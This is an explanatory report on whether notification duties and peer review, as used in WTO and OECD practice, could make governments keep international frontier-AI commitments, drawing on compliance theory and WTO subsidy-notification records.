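# Do notification duties and peer review make states keep international AI commitments?

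## What notification duties, peer review and international AI commitments are

Notification duties and peer review let governments monitor one another's policies without a court or an inspectorate. A notification duty requires a state to tell other states, through a common body, about listed kinds of laws, measures or events. In peer review, states periodically examine another state's policy, usually with a secretariat's report, questions and published conclusions. Trade and economic diplomats have relied on both methods for decades. Since 2023, governments have made a series of commitments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The question is whether the same two methods would make governments keep those commitments.

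The question arises because most international AI commitments are not legally binding, and hardly any include a procedure for checking whether governments keep them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) observed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The declarations from the four AI summits since 2023 create no body to examine the signatories and do not require them to report on what they have done, so a government can sign one and do nothing without having to explain why.

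### How the two methods look in practice

Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that plans a new technical regulation, such as a safety rule for electrical goods, must notify the other members if the rule could significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard. It must do this while it can still change the draft, and it must give others time to comment. This is called draft-stage notification. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, requires governments that adhere to its Code of Liberalisation of Capital Movements to notify it of measures that bear on the code.

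The WTO's form of peer review is the trade policy review. The secretariat and the government under review each write a report, and the other members then question that government at a meeting in Geneva. Under WTO rules, this review is not a basis for enforcement. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention obliges its parties to make bribing foreign officials a crime. The parties examine one another's laws and prosecutions in stages and publish recommendations.

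A state can have a binding duty to notify others of a policy even when it is free to choose that policy. This is somewhat relevant to AI, where governments have agreed on very little of substance.

### Implementation, compliance and effectiveness

Scholars of treaties distinguish several things that "keeping a commitment" can mean. Implementation means adopting the domestic laws and setting up the bodies needed to carry out a commitment. Compliance means behaving in practice as the commitment requires. Effectiveness means reducing the problem the commitment was meant to solve.

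Suppose a state promises other states that it will test frontier models before their release. It implements the promise when its parliament passes a testing law and sets up an institute to do the work, but it may still fail to comply. The government might let a developer release a model a week before the institute finishes testing it, or the institute might open with a fraction of the staff it needs. There is already a similar concern about staffing in Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain judged the projected staff and budget of the European Commission's AI Office inadequate for the enforcement ahead of it, and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

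A country can also do what a testing promise would require without a law behind it. The United States has no federal statute that requires tests before release. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, has agreements to assess models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. If those companies hand over every frontier model, the United States does what such a promise would require for as long as they choose to cooperate.

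Faithful testing also does not guarantee that the danger shrinks. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has cautioned that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Changing the wording of a test can also shift a model's score considerably. A state could test every model on time and still miss a dangerous capability, or the harmful model could come from a country that made no commitments.

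These distinctions determine how much a given piece of evidence is worth. Laws and agencies are much easier to document in a notification or review report than conduct is. A study that counts new statutes after a review therefore measures implementation, but doesn't show whether anyone behaved differently.

### What states have promised one another

The summit texts came first, and none is binding. At Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that they would identify AI safety risks of shared concern and build policies to address them, including tools for safety testing and more transparency from developers. A smaller group of governments, without China, also backed a chair's statement that gave governments a role in testing models before and after release. Of the summit texts, that statement is the closest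 to the testing promise in the example above.

In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration about cooperation on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU added a statement that aimed for shared thresholds for severe risk. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The Paris statement deals more with access, openness and energy use than with severe risks. CSIS treats the organisers' choice of the name "AI Action Summit" as one of several signs that safety had become less prominent.

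The latest text is the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Its preamble starts from the belief that all of humanity should share AI's benefits (Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations behind the declaration, and found no concrete commitments in it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gives a total of more than 90 countries and organisations and describes seven pillars for future cooperation. A draft held by the Council of the EU (2026) had already described the guidelines and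 principles as "voluntary and non-binding". The number of signatories has roughly tripled since Bletchley, but the text contains fewer commitments that they could break.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must report to a conference of the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done to implement the treaty.

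The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not yet in force. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of three months or slightly more. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three members. Because of the waiting period, ratifications in November could not have brought the treaty into force by December.

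The convention also leaves each party some choice over how it deals with private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. Norway declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, the clearest case so far of a domestic AI law that also implements an international commitment. But the convention is about human rights, and a state could comply with it fully without testing any models for dangerous capabilities.

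### What companies have promised

Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. At Seoul, 16 of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). CSIS now counts 20 signatories. Each company agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework that explains how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The framework must set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the company agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below them. Signatories also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in checking their adherence.

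The companies' commitments are voluntary, but they include a deadline and a document that anyone can look for. The state declarations have neither, so an outsider can check the companies more easily than the governments that hosted them.

The second set of company promises is an American accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed with President Trump at the end of September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it was voluntary. The accord gained deadlines only in early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards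 for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have held a compliance review by an independent board committee by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the accord is between companies and one government, no other state has standing to ask about it.

### What the law requires of developers

The binding rules on frontier AI are domestic or, in the EU's case, regional. They apply to companies, and apart from the EU's declaration under the Council of Europe convention, no government has promised other governments to keep them in place.

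The EU AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to document them and to publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). According to Lawfare, the delay the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 concerns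 high-risk AI systems and does not affect these powers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is deliberately similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators adopted California's threshold for a large developer, more than $500 million in annual revenue, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The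 act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive their safety reports (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to make developers pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit and framework duties do not apply until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

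CSIS compared nine AI governance frameworks, including the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It found that all nine call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation, but that they define catastrophe differently. The American state bills set the threshold at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. Any body that collected notifications from both sides would face this difference from the start.

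Congress has passed none of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, centred on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three serious proposals under consideration in early December. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. All three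 would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

Almost everything on this list is too new, or has too few procedures, to show whether notification or review changes what a state does. The Council of Europe's reporting duty does not apply to anyone because the treaty has no parties. The EU's enforcement powers are four months old, New York's law has not taken effect, and the summit declarations include no procedure whose effect could be measured.

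Trade and economic diplomacy have a long record, which researchers have studied in very different ways. Some compare the number of notifications WTO members owed with the number they submitted. Others follow what happened after one member questioned another's measure in committee, or test statistically whether trade policy reviews changed trade and trade policy. Officials who took part in OECD reviews have given accounts of them, and researchers have studied whether firms paid fewer bribes abroad after peers examined their home countries. Studies of public ratings, blacklists and treaty reports add cases in which publicity was the main pressure on a government. For AI, there is only an early and patchy record of which promises governments and companies have kept.

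## How reporting and review could change what a state does

A notification or review report changes policy only if somebody acts on the information in it. Jongen's *How can we make sure states do not only sign international anticorruption agreements...* distinguishes transparency, peer and public pressure, and learning as channels through which this can happen. Transparency means that outsiders can see what a government has done. Peer pressure comes from officials of other governments, while public pressure comes from voters, journalists, companies and campaign groups. Learning happens when officials find out how to keep a promise, or come to believe that they should.

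Scholars disagree about which of these channels matter because they disagree about why states break promises. Some blame the burden of keeping them, some blame unclear rules and weak administrations, and some look at whether officials have absorbed the norm behind the promise.

### Governments weigh the costs

On the enforcement account, a government breaks a promise when it gains by doing so. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. A country that cheats gains for a while because its partner has cut tariffs while it has not. The partner then punishes it by restoring high tariffs for a fixed number of periods. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so deeper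 cuts need longer punishments. A 5 percent cut needs two periods of punishment. Even if the punishment never ends, the countries cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. That figure depends on the model's assumed payoffs, but the general result that more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement does not depend on the exact number.

If this account is right, transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Japan broke it repeatedly and often secretly. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to the ones it knew about or suspected. More transparency would have helped with the violations it missed, but not with those it was already aware of.

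Oil tankers are a more successful case. Governments limited oil discharges at sea from 1954, but tankers discharged several times the legal limit until 1978. Governments then began to require separate ballast tanks, and a ship without the right certificate risked detention in port, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Nearly all owners installed the tanks. But the new rule made violations both easier to see and more expensive, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. The rule also changed the behaviour of shipowners, who are easier to punish than governments.

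States that violate their commitments are likely to report late, vaguely or not at all. A review will change what a state does only where the government would lose something from a bad result, such as a trade concession, a useful relationship or votes. Reporting and review work mainly through peer pressure and public pressure, both of which require transparency.

### Governments fall short without meaning to

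Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, explicitly assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They argue that nobody can measure the overall rate of compliance with international law or prove that states comply only when it suits them. They prefer their assumption because it is more useful to people who draft and run treaties. They accept that governments sometimes break treaties on purpose, but think that this is rare and that most failures come from ambiguous rules, a lack of capacity or the time that large changes take.

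The Reagan administration's missile defence programme shows how an ambiguous treaty term can cause problems. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union banned testing certain "components". To stay within the ban, the administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department, which checked every planned test against detailed internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were classified, so the Soviet Union could not know what the United States thought the treaty allowed. A duty to notify the other side of how each state interpreted the treaty would have addressed this problem.

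Many states miss reports because they lack the capacity to produce them. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of the members had fully met their duty to report their consumption. A group of experts found that most of the non-reporters were developing countries that could not comply without technical help. Chayes and Chayes interpret missing reports in general as a sign that a state gives reporting low priority or has a weak bureaucracy. They also point out that the ozone regime could not function without accurate data, and that its members and secretariat worked hard to fill the gaps, with some success.

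On the management account, a missing report is mainly a reason to offer help. Review is useful because it settles what a rule means and shows which ministries lack staff. It works through transparency and practical learning, and shaming a government that cannot comply achieves little.

Observers often can't tell whether a government changed its mind because of discussion or because it feared the consequences of refusing. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of the ABM Treaty. After years of argument with the United States, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. This outcome could reflect patient discussion, but the United States had also tied the issue to progress on future arms agreements, which gave the Soviet Union the kind of incentive to give way that Downs and colleagues describe.

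### Officials learn what others expect

On the socialisation account, contact with other governments can change what officials want, as well as what they expect to gain or lose. In *Why Comply?*, Checkel (2001) separates social learning, in which argument persuades officials, from social sanctioning, in which campaigners or foreign governments make it embarrassing to resist. Only learning changes officials' preferences. Officials who give in to shaming are still weighing the consequences, so public pressure fits the enforcement account even without formal sanctions.

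Checkel proposes five conditions under which persuasion is more likely to work:

- The issue is new or uncertain, or an earlier policy has failed.
- The officials have few settled beliefs that conflict with the message.
- The persuader is a respected member of a group to which they belong or want to belong.
- The persuader argues seriously and does not lecture.
- The conversation takes place in private, away from politics.

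To see whether this happens in practice, Checkel interviewed 85 participants in debates about Council of Europe norms on citizenship and minority rights in Germany and Ukraine. In Germany, which had a citizenship law from 1913 and institutions built around it, compliance came mostly through protest and calculation. In Ukraine, where many officials were new to the subject, persuasion played a larger part. Checkel treats the two cases as a first check on whether the idea is plausible, since they cannot show which of the five conditions mattered.

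In *How to Influence States* (2004), Goodman and Jinks argue that there is another social mechanism, acculturation, in which a state conforms to what surrounding states do without being persuaded or forced. Their example in *International Law and State Socialization* (2005), drawn from a historical study by Brian Simpson, is Britain and the Genocide Convention. Britain doubted that the convention was needed, but in December 1948 its representative warned that unless Britain voted for the text, it would be in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa. Britain voted in favour. Goodman and Jinks attribute the vote to an aversion to being an outlier, not to any real assessment of whether the convention was a good idea. However, a defender of the enforcement account could treat embarrassment as one more penalty.

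On this account, filing reports should become routine as officials get used to it, even if nobody punishes the states that don't. Reviews should have more effect when the same officials meet repeatedly and regard one another as colleagues. Bao and Hall emphasise this side of peer review in *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions*. The definition they use describes peer review as non-adversarial and reliant on mutual trust. They also cite research suggesting that states comply better with treaties they helped negotiate.

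Publishing a review's results invites public pressure but may make officials harder to persuade, since Checkel's fifth condition suggests that persuasion is easier in private. When states negotiated the review process for the UN Convention against Corruption, one group opposed site visits, publication and a role for civil society, while another considered them necessary. The opposition suggests that some governments expected openness to harm them.

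### What a reporting duty adds

A simple model makes the enforcement account more precise. A state complies when

cost of complying < probability of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose 40 by complying and 100 if exposed as a violator. Without reports, other states discover a violation with probability 0.2. The expected loss from violating is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than 40, so the state violates. If the state files reports that others can check and ask about, and this raises the probability of exposure to 0.6, the expected loss becomes 60 and the state complies. Reporting changes the state's decision here only if it raises the probability of exposure above 0.4.

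The size of the loss matters as much as the probability of exposure. If a state loses only 50 when exposed, its expected loss with reports is 0.6 × 50 = 30, and it breaks the commitment even though it reports. If nobody reacts to a violation, the loss is zero and better reporting makes no difference.

Chayes and Chayes are more optimistic about discovery. They argue, in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, that likely discovery deters violations even without sanctions because it reduces the benefit of cheating. In the model, violating saves the state 40. Suppose the state loses that saving if others find out, but suffers no other harm. With a 0.6 chance of discovery, the expected saving falls from 40 to 16, so the state is much less tempted but still expects to gain by violating. The risk of discovery would deter the state only if violating had some other drawback, such as the effort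 of hiding the violation.

The chance that a violation comes to light without reports depends on who it hurts. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) argues that monitoring arrangements depend on whether victims can easily detect a violation and whether their governments want to protect them. An exporter whose goods are stuck at a border knows immediately and can complain to its trade ministry, so trade violations are fairly likely to come out even if no one notifies them. If a government quietly lets a developer skip a promised safety test, there may be no victim until something goes wrong. A reporting duty would add more in that case, but the reports would also be harder to check.

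The other two accounts affect different parts of the model. Technical help lowers the cost of complying. If that cost falls from 40 to 15, the state complies even when the chance of exposure is only 0.2. Persuasion has a similar effect, because an official who believes in testing AI models no longer sees it as purely a cost.

### Why violators stay silent

The model has so far assumed that the state files its report. But a government may already have broken its promise when a report comes due. If it reports, its expected loss is 60. If it stays silent, the probability of exposure goes back to 0.2 and its expected loss is 20. It will therefore stay silent unless silence itself brings a loss of more than 40. If missing a report has no consequence, most reports will come from states that have kept their promises.

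A smaller penalty for silence can still lead an undecided state to comply. If the penalty is 30, a state that violates quietly loses 20 + 30 = 50, so it does better to comply if complying would lose it only 40. But a state that would lose 70 by complying would still violate and keep quiet, because it would lose 60 by reporting the violation.

Other states can also make silence less useful without punishing it. One way is counter-notification, in which a state reports a measure that another state should have notified but did not. If this raised the chance of exposing a silent violator from 0.2 to 0.5, the violator would save only 10 by staying silent.

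If 20 of 100 states violate a rule and don't report, while the other 80 comply, how much can an observer infer from a missing report?

| Compliers that report | Silent compliers | Silent violators | Share of silent states that violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 80 | 10 | 20 | 20 of 30, or two thirds |
| 20 of 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 of 80, or a quarter |

The two rows have the same number of violators but differ in how many honest states report. When most of them do, silence is good grounds for suspicion. When few do, a silent state is only slightly more likely to be a violator than a state picked at random (one in five). Dai notes that even suspicion of a violation can do damage and may therefore deter. But in the second row, anyone who accused every silent state would be wrong three times out of four, and governments would soon stop taking such accusations seriously.

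How much anyone can infer from a missing WTO notification depends on how many members notify and why honest states stay silent. Some have nothing to report, and they can say so with very little effort by filing a formal statement called a nil notification. Others lack the staff to write reports and need help before anyone can infer much from their silence.

### Who signs, and what they promise

A perfect record of reports and good conduct would not prove that a treaty works. In the model, any state whose cost of complying is below 20 complies without reports. If only such states signed a treaty, they would all comply, but the treaty would have changed nothing. Crediting the treaty with their compliance would ignore this selection effect. An American promise to test frontier models before release would raise the same problem, since CAISI already has agreements to do so.

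Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, raised this problem for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. Beth Simmons had found that states that accepted the article tended to comply with it. Von Stein asked whether the commitment caused this or whether the conditions that led states to sign would have made them comply anyway. A fair comparison has to control for everything that leads states to join, including factors that researchers can't observe directly.

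Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection is a serious problem but disputed von Stein's conclusions. They argued that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and also hold them to their promise when complying later becomes harder. They also objected to von Stein's statistical method because it relies on strong assumptions about how unobserved factors are distributed. Their first point seems logically right to me, but it does not show how large the constraining effect is, and neither does evidence of selection.

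States also choose what to promise, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they avoid promises they would find hard to keep. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts about the same number of mistakes in each. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, though her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

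Compliance rates leave out what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure they find many well-kept agreements shallow. The SALT II arms treaty let each superpower's total of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. They concede that compliance rates are generally high, and that showing these rates might mislead does not prove that enforcement matters.

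Chayes and Chayes had already replied that a shallow promise can lead to a deeper one. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a convention that required only cooperation on research and similar matters. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set a 50 percent cut in consumption by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed on a complete phase-out by the same date. A European agreement on air pollution also moved from general cooperation in 1979 to limits on sulphur dioxide in 1985 and nitrogen oxides in 1988.

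Downs and colleagues answer that where trade rules became deeper, enforcement also became stronger. The WTO made approval of retaliation nearly automatic, whereas the accused state could block it under the WTO's predecessor. Both sides have a point, and the ozone case does not settle the disagreement, since a promise can deepen just because the problem has become cheaper to solve. The test for the AI summits is whether later texts contain more demanding commitments than earlier ones, and the New Delhi declaration did not.

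### What would tell the accounts apart

The three accounts lead to different expectations about things that researchers can observe.

| Observation | If states weigh costs | If rules are unclear or capacity is short | If officials learn norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fails to report | States with something to hide, including rich ones | Mostly states with small administrations | Mostly newcomers |
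| Technical help arrives | Violators still don't report | Reporting improves quickly | Reporting improves if the help brings lasting contact |
| Silence starts to cost something | Reporting rises | States without staff still don't report | Little change |
| Reviews become public | Conduct improves | Little change | Persuasion gets harder |
| Reviews stop | Old conduct returns | Conduct lasts as long as the staff and money do | Conduct lasts |

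The first row is the easiest to check, since it needs only a list of which states owed a report and which sent one. A lack of staff would not easily explain why a rich state reports promptly on most subjects but not on the one where its partners suspect a violation. The last row would be the most informative, but governments rarely stop a review just to test its effect.

Interviews can help identify motives, although officials have reasons to present themselves well. To address this, Checkel compared what the same people said at different times and in different settings, and checked it against documents. Someone persuaded by argument should give much the same reasons in private as in public, while someone who is only imitating others should have few reasons to give. Jongen surveyed and interviewed participants in the OECD's anti-bribery reviews, who described both pressure and learning, so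 a single review may influence different governments in different ways.

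## How often states notify the WTO when they must

The WTO secretariat's records since 1995 show which members fail to report and on which subjects. Since then, members have submitted nearly four fifths of the regular and one-time notifications they owed on trade in goods. But sixteen months after the deadline for 2025 subsidy notifications, more than half of members had still not submitted any.

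### What members must report about subsidies

The WTO Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures limits the subsidies that governments may give and lets members impose extra tariffs, called countervailing duties, to offset foreign subsidies. Article 25 obliges each member to notify the others of its specific subsidies, meaning those that go to particular companies, industries or regions. For each programme, the member must report the subsidy's form, purpose, amount and duration, with enough statistics for other members to judge its effect on trade.

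Under the agreement, members must submit a full notification every three years, with updates in between. In practice, the subsidies committee, on which all members sit, asks for a "new and full" notification every second year by 30 June, in an agreed format. Other members can then ask questions about it in the committee.

A member without specific subsidies must file a nil notification. Each member judges for itself whether it has any subsidies worth reporting (Valencia 2024, *WTO members' notification obligations over time*). The secretariat counts a one-line nil notification the same as a list of several hundred programmes.

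Article 25 also lets a member report another member's subsidy (counter-notification) if it has first raised the omission with that member and no notification follows promptly. In October 2011 the United States counter-notified nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones. China filed an overdue notification for 2005 to 2008 later that month, though its officials had probably been working on it before the United States acted. Counter-notification requires officials to research another country's laws and budgets, so only governments with staff to spare can do much of it.

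### The filing record since 2013

By 30 October 2026, 73 of the WTO's 166 members had filed their subsidy notification for 2025, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The committee's chair, Raimondas Alisauskas of Lithuania, contrasted this rate of 44 percent with 77 percent for 1995. That comparison probably exaggerates the decline, because members have had three decades to send in a late notification for 1995 and only sixteen months for 2025.

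It is fairer to compare notifications the same length of time after their deadlines. Williams reports in *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies* that 89 members had not filed for 2015 by October 2016, also sixteen months after a deadline. The April 2026 figures come from the WTO's account of that month's committee meeting, which appears in ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026).

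| Notification for | Date of count | Months since the deadline | Members that had not filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | October 2016 | 40 | 63 |
| 2015 | October 2016 | 16 | 89 |
| 2021 | April 2026 | 58 | 80 |
| 2023 | April 2026 | 34 | 78 |
| 2025 | April 2026 | 10 | 100 |
| 2025 | October 2026 | 16 | 93 |

Sixteen months after the deadline, 54 percent of members had not filed their subsidy notifications in 2016 and 56 percent had not in 2026, which is hardly a change. But fewer members now catch up later. Forty months after the 2013 deadline, 63 members still had not filed, whereas 80 had not filed for 2021 after almost five years. A count taken between 2016 and 2026, reported in All Ag News' *Half of WTO Members Haven't Filed Subsidy Reports*, found 57 members missing for 2015, so about 32 governments had filed for that year after October 2016. In April 2026, more members were missing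 for 2021 than for 2023, which suggests that some governments start filing again without filling earlier gaps.

The European Union also makes the record look better. The EU and each of its 27 countries are separate WTO members, and the committee's 2026 meetings examined notifications for all of them. If the secretariat counts them separately, as a total of 166 members implies, they make up 28 of the 73 filers, and only 45 of the other 138 members, about a third, had filed.

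### What the overall rate counts

Members seem to meet their other notification duties much better. They sent the WTO a record 5,206 notifications about technical barriers to trade in 2025. The secretariat reports that members had submitted 77.6 percent of the notifications they owed under the goods agreements as a whole by the end of 2024, and 78.7 percent by the end of 2025. These figures and the 44 percent for subsidies measure different things.

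In its training slides, the WTO defines the submission rate as

notifications submitted ÷ notifications expected × 100

The secretariat can calculate this only where it knows how many notifications to expect. It knows the number for one-time duties, such as telling the WTO about a law when an agreement enters into force, and for regular duties, such as the one on subsidies. It doesn't know the number for ad hoc duties, which arise only when a member does something. For example, no one has a list of all the draft technical regulations that governments ought to notify. The secretariat's report therefore covers only regular and one-time notifications, according to WTO documents, and the 78.7 percent excludes the 5,206 notifications about technical barriers. The number of those notifications may have reached a record because governments became more open or because they wrote more rules.

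The overall rate is also a running total since 1995, so a notification that arrives ten years late raises it as much as one that arrives on time. A member that met a one-time duty in 1996 still counts as having met it. One-time duties raise the overall rate. The WTO found that its members among the least-developed countries, the United Nations' category for the poorest states, had submitted 60.2 percent of one-time notifications but 39.9 percent of regular ones.

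The figures for agriculture are easier to compare with the overall rate because they also accumulate over the years. At the end of 2024, 1,030 notifications on domestic farm support were outstanding, or 34 percent of those due, as were 802 on farm export subsidies, or 24 percent, according to the WTO's *Annual Report*. So members have done somewhat worse on farm support than on goods as a whole, but this gap is far smaller than the one between 78.7 and 44 percent.

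### Why members report rules more readily than subsidies

Even with these corrections, governments send thousands of notifications a year about draft regulations, while most of them miss a subsidy notification due every two years. One obvious reason is that a subsidy notification can provide evidence against the government that sends it. Baliño (2020), in *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist*, points out that notifications can be a significant factor in legal disputes. The stakes in those disputes are high. In 2020 a WTO arbitrator allowed the EU to take nearly $4 billion in countermeasures over American subsidies to Boeing. Article 25 provides that notifying a measure does not prejudge its legal status, but a rival can still use the information.

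Fear of exposure doesn't seem to explain why some members don't file. China, the EU, the United States, Japan and South Korea are among the biggest subsidisers, and all of them filed for 2025. The members that the secretariat singled out in 2026 for help with overdue notifications include Burundi, Tonga and Belize, whose subsidies are unlikely to provoke a legal case. Fear may have more influence on what the large economies leave out of their notifications, but the filing record can't show those omissions.

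A shortage of staff fits the pattern better. Under the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, members must notify where they publish their import, export and transit procedures, which is unlikely to incriminate them. Every developed member has done so in full, compared with 71 percent of developing members and 40 percent of the least developed, according to the WTO's *Global status of notifications*. Subsidy notifications take more work. Baliño explains that a government often has to collect information from several national agencies and from regional and local governments.

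But poverty does not decide whether a government notifies. Burkina Faso, Comoros, Haiti and Lesotho, all least-developed countries, filed notifications for 2025, and Comoros joined the WTO only in 2024. Meanwhile Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which can afford the staff, are on the WTO's list of governments invited to its 2026 subsidy workshop. Members outside the least-developed group were invited only if they had submitted no subsidy notification for at least the last four cycles.

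Some governments also send the same committee one kind of document and not another. Botswana is on the workshop list too, although the subsidies committee reviewed three notifications about its legislation in April 2026. Developing countries in general are able to notify, and they sent a record 1,608 notifications about food safety and animal and plant health measures in 2024. Members have designated authorities to send those notifications, and an official drafting a food safety rule already has the relevant information. Subsidy notifications are due every two years whether or not anyone in the government is thinking about subsidies, and the information is spread across ministries that have no other reason to collect it.

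Unclear definitions make that collection harder. Under the agreement, a subsidy is a financial contribution by a government that confers a benefit on the recipient, and members must notify it only if it is also specific. Classifying a cheap loan from a state-owned bank, or a tax break open to any company that builds in a poor region, takes some legal analysis. The programme for the WTO's November 2026 workshop includes small-group exercises in which officials identify the elements of a subsidy in different scenarios. Such difficulties would be expected under the management account in the previous section.

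Still, vague definitions cannot account for most of the missing notifications. An official who is unsure whether a programme counts can list it anyway, and members have sent thousands of notifications under the rule on technical barriers, which has its own vague condition, a "significant" effect on trade. Members also often fail to notify when the duty is clear. They must notify their laws on customs valuation, the method for deciding what an import is worth, but Fibre2Fashion reported that only 121 had done so, leaving about a quarter of members that had not. Only 94 had answered a checklist about how they apply the rules.

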